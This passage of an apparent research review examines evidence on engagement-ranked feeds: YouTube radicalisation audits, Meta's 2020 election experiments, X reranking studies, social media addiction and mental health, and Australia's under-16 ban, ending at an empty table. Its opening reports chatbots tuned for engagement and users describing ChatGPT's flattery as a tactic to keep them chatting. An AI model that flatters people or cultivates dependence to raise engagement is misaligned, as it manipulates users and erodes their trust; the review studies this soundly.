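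Companies have continued to tune chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of raising engagement. Seven of the eight models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. The main training signal came from paid annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues found users' own signals too noisy for that role, so they used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the person wrote again within ten minutes, and only to select training examples. Users' approval therefore shaped the chatbot only indirectly, but a week-long test of engagement still can't show whether people enjoy a character or have come to depend on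 it.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which many people called ChatGPT's flattery a business decision to keep them engaged, and one compared it to social media. These opinions aren't evidence of OpenAI's motives. The study also found that flattery can drive people away, since some users stopped chatting with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks.

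Much less is known about how chatbots in use treat vulnerable people. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) noted in June 2026 that nobody had yet measured this systematically for companion chatbots. It used real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to infer the reward that would best explain each chatbot's replies, which made it possible to compare how each one responds to different users and whether this changes over weeks of conversation. An inferred reward describes what a chatbot does, but the company may have trained it on something else. To find out whether approval training taught a chatbot to treat susceptible people differently, researchers would need to compare versions trained with and without users' ratings, and only the companies have those versions.

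## Do engagement-ranked feeds make people more extreme or more hostile?

Political extremism was Russell's main example of what an algorithm might do to its users, and people often blame ranked feeds for it. That accusation could mean that a feed changes what people see, what they believe about an issue such as immigration, or how they feel about people who vote the other way. Political scientists call dislike of the other side affective polarisation, to distinguish it from disagreement over policy. Any of the three can change without the others. For example, someone may watch a hundred videos about a border wall only to mock them, without changing their view of immigration, or may come to loathe people who vote the other way while keeping the same opinions on policy.

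Researchers also have to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice, since a person who watches extreme videos may have gone looking for them.

### YouTube's "rabbit hole"

In the late 2010s, journalists and non-profits suspected YouTube of leading viewers step by step towards the far right. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, ran the first large test of this idea. They compared three groups of channels:

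- the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ
- the alt-lite, who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them
- the alt-right, who support ideas such as a white ethnostate

YouTube doesn't publish who watches what, but comments are public, so the researchers used 72 million comments to track people across channels. About half of the people who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on the milder channels. Year after year, people who had commented only on the milder channels began commenting on alt-right ones, far more often than people who had started on ordinary media channels.

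Some people did move towards the extreme, but their comments can't show why. To examine the algorithm, the researchers collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed them. This viewer could easily get from the Intellectual Dark Web to the alt-lite, but could reach the alt-right only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations. The recommendations weren't personalised and covered only one summer, while the commenters had moved over many years and may differ from other viewers.

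Other researchers tracked real people's browsing for months. According to a summary in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), these people didn't, on average, watch more radical content over time or as a session got longer, and those who watched it on YouTube also tended to find it elsewhere. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) cites a study in which most viewers of far-right videos arrived from a search, the home page or another website, not by following a chain of recommendations. This is evidence against the "rabbit hole" theory, but it doesn't rule out the algorithm's influence, because YouTube's home page is itself a list of recommendations.

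Browsing records show what people clicked on but not what else YouTube offered them. Audits with automated accounts can record what YouTube recommends. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes two such audits, both using accounts with no viewing history. In one, about 5% of the paths through the recommendations led from moderate to extreme channels, and in the other 16% did. Neither figure is very informative, because the audits don't show what a real person would have watched instead.

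### Bots with a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their experiment to supply that comparison. They had the viewing records of a large panel of Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and used them as follows:

1. Four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos that a real person watched, so YouTube has the same evidence about all four.
2. One account goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the person watched.
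3. The other three follow rules. One always picks the top "up next" video, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the home page.
4. The researchers score every video by how partisan its channel is, and compare the accounts.

Suppose the person's next 60 videos have an average score of 0.20 and the "up next" account's have an average of 0.12. The person then chose videos that were 0.08 more partisan than those the recommender would have supplied. (These scores are invented.)

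The experiment used the viewing histories of 125 people. Most were heavy viewers of far-right channels, whom the researchers deliberately included because they are rare. In the full sample, about 1% of histories were in the far-right group and 66% in the centrist group. Under all three rules, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

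In a second experiment, accounts that had watched far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos. They lasted longer on the home page, especially for accounts that had watched 120 far-right videos rather than 30.

This method separates the algorithm's effect from the viewer's choices more cleanly than any other in the YouTube research, but it has two gaps. First, the accounts start with a viewing history that YouTube's recommendations helped to form, so what looks like the person's own taste after 60 videos may partly reflect earlier recommendations. Second, real viewers don't pick videos at random. A sidebar with one far-right video and 29 moderate ones counts as moderate here, even though a viewer looking for far-right videos would find one to click.

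YouTube began to demote borderline videos in 2019, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied a different system from the one people used in 2016. Their results are good evidence that YouTube now tends to steer partisan viewers toward more moderate videos, but they can't show that it always did. Nobody outside the company can rerun the old version.

### Filter bubbles on Facebook

A filter bubble is a feed so personalised that people see only views they already share. Tech Policy Press summarises the best data on whether Facebook creates them, which come from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. One study of 208 million American adults compared the political news they could have seen from their friends, pages and groups with the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they clicked on or reacted to. Liberals and conservatives had less political news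 in common at each successive stage.

In a letter about the study, the political scientist Solomon Messing objected that the data on individual stories didn't support blaming the algorithm. The researchers replied that he had accepted the differences were statistically significant. So the two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether the differences are large enough to matter.

Complete bubbles are uncommon. Only 20.6% of Facebook users got more than three quarters of what they saw from sources that shared their politics. In one of the experiments, ranking increased the share of content from both like-minded and opposing sources, and reduced the share from sources in between. Like-minded sources made up 53.7% of the ranked feed and 48.1% of a chronological feed, while opposing sources made up 20.7% and 18.7%.

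The partnership also tested whether seeing less from like-minded sources would change people's attitudes. For three months, Facebook showed some users about a third less content from these sources. Most of what replaced it came from neither side. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about the other party.

### Switching off the ranked feed

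From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the same partnership gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed. This is the experiment that cut the time people spent on both apps and raised the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people also saw more political content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content (almost half as much, according to Tech Policy Press). Their feelings about the other party, views on issues and political knowledge didn't change significantly.

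A related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton SPIA, 2023) removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. This cut the share of political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6% (Scimex). People knew less about the news as a result, but were no less polarised.

A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out an effect too small for the experiment to detect. In a blog post about the results, Cunningham (2023) calculated that each of the three feed experiments found an effect on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Between 1978 and 2020, the average gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other one grew from about 25 to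 50 degrees, a rise of 1.08 standard deviations. On that scale, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.7 degrees, slightly more than the average yearly rise over that period. The experiments therefore suggest that any effect on affective polarisation was small, but not necessarily zero.

The chronological group was also partly exposed to algorithms. Their friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. And people in this group used some of the time they saved to browse TikTok and YouTube.

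### The emergency changes

Facebook changed the comparison feed while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper hadn't mentioned these changes. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the vote.

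Guess's team reported that the ranked feed showed 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, a normal ranked feed would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological one. The true correction could be smaller, because the changes seem to have started only on 3 November, almost halfway through. It could also be larger, because false claims probably surged after the election and hid part of the changes' effect. Either way, the ranked feed's advantage shrinks but probably doesn't disappear.

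The journal *Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism with an editorial titled "Context matters in social media", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The dispute is mostly about what people saw. The attitude surveys took place on average about six weeks into the experiment, in early November, so the emergency changes had little time to affect the answers. But according to Cunningham, Facebook had reduced partisan content before the experiment began, so both groups had calmer feeds than usual.

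Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Munger adds in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the results go out of date quickly. Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, so the 2020 experiment tested a version of the app that is no longer in use.

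### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Later researchers worked without the company's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that intercepts a person's X feed and reorders it within about three seconds. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

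A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the experiment, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what people saw.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. After three days with their normal feeds, some people spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down their feeds and saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. Others got extra hostile posts from their own side, about 11 a day, and saw 23% more than their control group. The day after the experiment ended, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, and the second group felt 2.5 degrees colder.

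Both margins of error are wide. The true effect of removing hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. But the two halves of the experiment moved people in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which would be an odd coincidence if neither effect were real. Most participants also didn't notice any change to their feeds, so they probably weren't giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards, so these emotional effects seem to fade quickly.

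This shows that hostile posts make people more hostile, but not how much of the hostility is due to X's algorithm. To estimate that, we need to know how many more hostile posts people see because of the algorithm. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives a rough idea. It found hostility in 46% of political tweets in the algorithmic feed and 38% of those in the chronological feed.

Going from 46% back to 38% would remove about a sixth of the hostile posts. If the effect is proportional, the results from Piccardi's first group suggest that this would warm people's feelings by about 0.4 degrees. Going from 38% to 46% would increase hostile posts by about a fifth, which the second group's results suggest would cool people's feelings by about 2.3 degrees. These estimates are rough because they mix two definitions of hostility and two years, but the large gap between them shows how little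 is known about the size of the algorithm's own contribution.

It is also unclear whether hostile political posts get more engagement than other political posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and those people used the services less. On Facebook they spent about 9% less time a day, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). The algorithms still selected as much toxic content for them as before.

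### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments took a ranked feed away from people who were used to one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave a ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two, and about a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed picked at random, so some were moved to the ranked feed, some were moved off it, and the rest kept the feed they had.

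The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who didn't:

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a poor view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
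| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The group in the second column was three times as large (3,759 people against 1,206), so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Switching the ranked feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

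The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists, especially conservative ones, than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organisations. Some people who switched the algorithm on began to follow those activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed includes every account they follow.

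In the same paper, 25.2% of those who had switched the algorithm on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable after seven weeks, compared with 19.6% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed and 23.4% of long-standing users of the ranked feed. The newcomers ended up close to the long-standing users, which fits the explanation that the effect comes early and then lasts.

The two groups had chosen their original feeds, though, so they may differ in ways that affect how they respond. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits left the results unchanged, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality.

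The experiment is good evidence that a ranked feed can change beliefs, but a conservative shift isn't the same as extremism. The shift occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. It may be particular to X in 2023, since the effect depends on what the algorithm promotes. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company.

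### Why the results differ

Trial length doesn't explain why the results from X and Meta disagree. Piccardi's participants on X had altered feeds for only a week, while Meta's had them for up to three months.

Meta's study was also large enough to detect such an effect. On the scale above, 2.1 degrees is about 0.09 standard deviations, three times the largest effect the Meta experiments could have missed. Chance could still account for some of the difference, because the lower end of Piccardi's range, 0.15 degrees, is easily consistent with Meta's results.

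A better explanation is that the experiments changed different things by very different amounts. Uncivil posts made up about 3% of Facebook feeds in 2020, according to figures that Cunningham reproduces, so the chronological feed changed fewer than two posts in a hundred by halving them. Piccardi's extension pushed down nearly ten in a hundred. The chronological feed also showed people more political and untrustworthy content, which may have offset the effect of less incivility.

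The experiments also measured different outcomes. People can change their minds about a news story within weeks, while their feelings about a party may have formed over decades. This would explain why Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions but none on affective polarisation. Even a six-month trial on three platforms, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), reduced affective polarisation by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

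Lasting changes in whom people follow could also explain Meta's results. By 2020, most American users had used a ranked feed for years, and three months without one left their friends, pages and groups in place. Messing had noted that the algorithms that recommend these connections may themselves polarise people's networks. But nobody has published a trial that switches ranking on for Facebook users who never had it, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

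Gauthier and colleagues support the idea with a 2018 experiment in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month and found that their political polarisation fell. But Cunningham points out that much of the effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The experiment's two measures of affective polarisation showed no significant change.

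### Effects beyond the person in the trial

Like Facebook's own tests of its 2018 change, these experiments can't measure how politicians and other users adapt to ranked feeds, because nearly everyone outside the trial still has a ranked feed. Lerman argues that polarisation comes mostly from people's reactions to one another's hostility, so it can grow even without filter bubbles. If so, experiments on individuals will miss most of the effect.

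Cunningham guessed that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments measured, because they cut an individual's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for six weeks, while the theory concerns everybody's exposure over many years. Twenty times 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6, more than half of the rise in American affective polarisation since 1978.

However, this calculation multiplies an upper limit by a guess. If the feed has no effect on individuals, multiplying by twenty still gives zero, unless the network produces hostility by some other route. The calculation shows that the Meta results are compatible with a large effect, but it provides no evidence that one exists.

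### Polarisation before ranked feeds

Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Affective polarisation in the United States had been growing for about twenty years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cunningham also estimates that social media supplies only about a quarter of the political news that Americans see, and that cable television and talk radio each supply about as much partisan news as social media does.

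The evidence about internet use has limited relevance to ranked feeds. It stops in 2012, a few years after Facebook began to rank its feed and four years before Twitter did, so it covers almost none of the period in which feeds were ranked. Television programmes also report on what happens online, so people who never go online can still encounter it.

Research covering a dozen countries from 1978 to 2020 found that affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others, with no clear link to internet access or to how many people read news online. Ranked feeds could still increase hostility where politics is already bitter, as in the United States, with its two dominant parties and partisan television channels. But they can't be enough on their own to turn voters against one another, because people in countries where hostility fell were using the same apps.

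## What have these feeds done to people's time and mental health?

People also blame ranked feeds for taking more of their time than they want to give, and for making them unhappy. In most studies of these questions, researchers pay people to use an app less, or compare people who have access to it with people who don't. Both methods measure the effect of the whole app, including friends' messages, photos, ads and the ranking, so an effect of using Instagram isn't necessarily caused by its algorithm.

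The evidence for ranking's effect on time is more direct than the evidence for its effect on mental health. Meta's chronological-feed experiment in 2020 showed that ranking keeps people on Facebook and Instagram longer, but it did not show whether they wanted to stay.

### Habit and self-control

Economists usually divide addiction into two parts. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who happily practises the piano every day has a habit but no self-control problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, designed an experiment to measure the two separately.

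In the spring of 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then offered randomly chosen people one or both of these:

- **A bonus:** for three weeks, people earned $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use.
- **A limit:** people could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day and was usually hard to override.

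The experiment tested for habit by paying people a bonus to use the apps less. If use weren't habit-forming, they would be expected to go back to their old use as soon as the payments stopped. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while they were earning the bonus. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

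The limit tool tests for self-control problems, since someone who already spends as long as they want on an app has no use for a tool that can only stop them. Without being paid to, 78% of people with access to the tool set limits that affected them and kept them into the final weeks. Access reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

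Habit makes the long-run effect of poor self-control larger than 22 minutes a day. In the bonus results, each minute cut led to a further cut of about 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks (19 ÷ 56) and 0.21 in the three weeks after that. If the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate, the later cuts add up to about 0.92 minutes, so a lasting cut of 22 minutes would grow to roughly 42. Allcott and colleagues used a fuller model and estimated 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time people spent on these apps.

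Individuals differ widely from the average. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones.

People also predicted their own use fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, which supports the assumption in Kleinberg's model that people foresee how long they will stay. But those who were due to receive the bonus hardly cut down before it began, even though they had three weeks' notice and correctly predicted that it would reduce their later use. Cutting down early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn.

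The 31% doesn't measure how much use recommender systems cause, because it includes time in web browsers, and the participants reported similar trouble with exercise, healthy eating and saving for retirement, which have no feed. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, with volunteers who weren't typical of Americans. The survey guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers think a limit tool without that guidance would have had a smaller effect. But they didn't track TikTok, and short videos have since spread to most of the other apps, so the figure could be higher now.

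Users can also benefit greatly from platforms they overuse. The 2026 brief values the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users, but it cites estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

### Staying because everyone else does

Researchers usually estimate such values by asking how much they would have to pay someone to leave a platform while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this makes platforms look too valuable, because part of what people are paying to avoid is being left out. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the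 researchers would carry out some of their choices with real money. For TikTok, users' average answers were:

1. If the student leaves and everyone else stays, the student wants $55.
2. If the other students taking part at the same university have been asked to leave too, in return for money, the student wants $39.
3. If the student and all the others taking part leave together, the student would pay $24 to make it happen.

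For Instagram, the first two prices averaged $47 and $37, and users would pay an average of $6 for everyone to leave. Not all users agreed, but 60% of those on TikTok and 46% of those on Instagram would pay for everyone to leave.

It seems contradictory to demand $55 to give up something that one would pay $24 to abolish. Suppose that one student's feelings match the TikTok averages, and count a world without TikTok as zero. The student's position in each case is then worth:

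| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| The student doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 follows from the first and third answers. Using TikTok along with everyone else is $24 worse for this student than a world without it, and leaving alone is another $55 worse. So the student is better off on TikTok whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up at −$24, although they would be at zero if they left together.

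When asked why they stayed on a platform they would prefer not to exist, users most often cited fear of missing out. Students also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction, according to a summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average payment for removing it from $24 to $43.

The trap could arise even on a service with a purely chronological feed, as long as people who stayed away felt excluded. But the second price hints at the value of personalisation. TikTok lost only $16 of its $55 value when the other students left, which roughly measures what connection with them was worth. Much of the other $39 probably comes from videos by strangers, which the recommender system chooses. Some of it may come from friends elsewhere, or from the pleasure of having something that others lack.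 The feed may therefore be good entertainment even for people who wish the whole app would disappear.

The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or seeing their friends on their phones. People still placed a high value on map apps, even if everyone would lose them together. This rules out a general dislike of apps, but not a particular dislike of social media.

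The sample is a bigger problem. Only 57% of students who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to join a study that might involve deactivating their accounts. People who are willing to leave a platform probably value it less than those who refuse.

### Quitting Facebook and Instagram

In 2018 Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists tested whether leaving Facebook makes people happier. They studied 2,897 users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Leaving improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group of 100 up by three or four places.

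The partnership between Meta and outside academics ran a much larger version before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, and the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks without the app.

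At the end of the study, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved their combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

These effects are small. Averaged over both apps and all three feelings, the change is roughly equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments, such as therapy or mindfulness training, typically improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

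Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users by age and sex. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 improved the most. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and anyone who checks enough groups will find some differences by chance. But the result for young women matches a concern raised before the experiment.

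According to phone records, people who left Instagram freed about 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Those who left Facebook freed 37 minutes a day and spent about three quarters of it on other apps. So the experiment mostly compared one set of apps with another, and several of the replacements also had personalised feeds. If such feeds are harmful in general, much of the harm would have continued in both groups.

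Each person also left Facebook while their friends stayed, which was the worst position in the TikTok table. They may have felt better without Facebook but worse for missing out, and the survey measured only the combined effect. But fewer than one in a hundred of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who agreed to leave for $25 a week may have had more to gain from leaving.

Leaving Facebook also had a drawback, according to *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024). People who left knew less about general news, although they may also have believed less misinformation.

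In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the bonus raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, the same as in the 2018 experiment, mainly because people could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Happiness, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. Most participants felt that their phones made their lives better, while 19% said their phones made their lives worse.

### Facebook before it had a feed

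Experiments on individuals can't measure what happens when a platform reaches a whole community. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied this using Facebook's spread from college to college, which began at Harvard in February 2004 and continued over the next two and a half years. They worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges and combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health.

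They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Suppose that depression rises from 27% to 30% at a college with Facebook and from 24% to 25% at one without. The first college had more depression to begin with, but it also got worse by two percentage points more, and the method attributes those two points to Facebook. (These colleges are invented.)

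Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and is about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect was stronger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or weren't in a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, perhaps because they saw many photos of parties.

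The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at every kind of college. Eckles (2023) doubts this in *thefacebook and mental health trends* because the comparison relies heavily on elite universities, which got Facebook first, and community colleges, which got it late. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, and the gap was about as large as the estimated effect. Excluding those colleges lowers the estimate to 0.059, which is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that excluding them could make the effect look too small, because their students had used Facebook the longest. Their paper also compares students at the same college who had different lengths of exposure, which avoids Eckles's main objection.

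Facebook had no feed at the time, and students visited one another's profiles instead. If the effect is real, it suggests that social media can harm people even without a ranked feed, simply by making it easier to compare themselves with others.

A recommender system could make such comparisons worse. Lerman argues that posts showing ideal bodies and enviable lives provoke quick, predictable reactions, so an algorithm trained on engagement will show more of them. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it by changing only the ranking. The Twitter audit came closer, but it measured only how people felt as they read each tweet.

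### The dispute over teenagers

The deactivation experiments studied adults, but the public debate is mostly about teenagers. Young people's mental health has clearly declined in American surveys, though the cause is disputed. The number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the previous year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018.

The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), mainly blame smartphones and social media for the decline in teenagers' mental health. They point out that the decline began as these technologies spread, and that it was worst among girls, who use social media more than boys do. Heavy users also report more depression. Twenge and Haidt think social media changed adolescence even for teenagers who stay off it, because their friends spend less time together in person.

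Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who are also psychologists, think the evidence is too weak for such a strong conclusion. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, or something else may cause both the unhappiness and the phone use. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This is a correlation of about 0.06, which would mean that about 52% of the heavier-using half of teenagers have below-average well-being, compared with 48% of the lighter-using half. Odgers also worries that blaming phones will distract people from other causes of mental illness.

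Twenge and Haidt reply that the 0.4% figure combines results for boys and girls, and for activities as different as watching television and using Instagram. They find a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily.

More correlational studies probably won't settle how these feeds affect mental health. In the 2020 deactivation study, the usual non-experimental methods, applied to the same data, gave results that differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

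The experiments partly support both sides. The gain for young women who left Instagram fits Haidt and Twenge's concern about girls, but most of the measured effects are small, as their critics would expect. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of people that age by only about 17% of that amount.

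That doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because five weeks away from one app is very different from growing up in a generation that uses several. The college study comes closer to testing Haidt and Twenge's claim about whole communities. Under assumptions its authors call relatively strong, Facebook's arrival would account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. But the study covered only college students and a version of Facebook that no longer exists.

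Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. Lerman (2026) cites meta-analyses that consistently link heavier use of digital platforms to poorer mental health, but these links are correlations too. Research described in Gilbert's *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (2026) suggests that parents, schools and the age children start may matter as much as restricting access. Parents who make their children wait probably differ from other parents in many ways, so the effect of waiting is hard to isolate.

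### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Most under-16s stayed on the platforms, so the law did not test what happens when a whole age group leaves at once.

Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the country's social media ban for under-16s took effect and again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two thirds of participants had encountered an age check, but often it only asked them to state their age or supply a photo. Some 15% to 19% said they used a fake account, and 9% to 29% used somebody else's. Daily use didn't change among 12- and 13-year-olds,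 fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

Other surveys had similar results. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, with clear drops for YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, but that about eight in ten still used social media. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) described a July 2026 survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

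These results cover access and use but not mental health, and surveys of this size would be unlikely to detect a change in mental health. If the law made 15% of teenagers quit, and quitting improved each one's mood by 0.1 standard deviations (about as much as for the young women who left Instagram), the average mood of all teenagers would rise by only 0.015 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

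The law could also be hard on the teenagers who obey it. If Bursztyn's findings about college students apply to them too, they would benefit most if all their friends left with them. But they have lost their accounts while most of their friends are still online.

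## Did the companies foresee and accept these effects?

Researchers still dispute how much harm feeds do, but in 2026 American courts had to decide what Meta and Google had known about it. A company can stand in one of four positions towards an effect of its product:

1. Nobody at the company expected it.
2. Staff foresaw it as a risk, and the company went ahead.
3. Staff discovered it after launch, and the company left the cause in place.
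4. The company wanted it.

An effect can start as a possible risk and later become a known problem. In 2017, one Facebook employee raised the risk of giving extra weight to angry reactions, and two years later it was a known problem. It also matters who knew, because a slide proves that its author knew about an effect, but not that the people who made the decision did.

The table sorts the main effects by the position the evidence best supports. It separates features engineers wrote by hand from patterns an algorithm learned.

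| Effect | Cause | Position |
|---|---|---|
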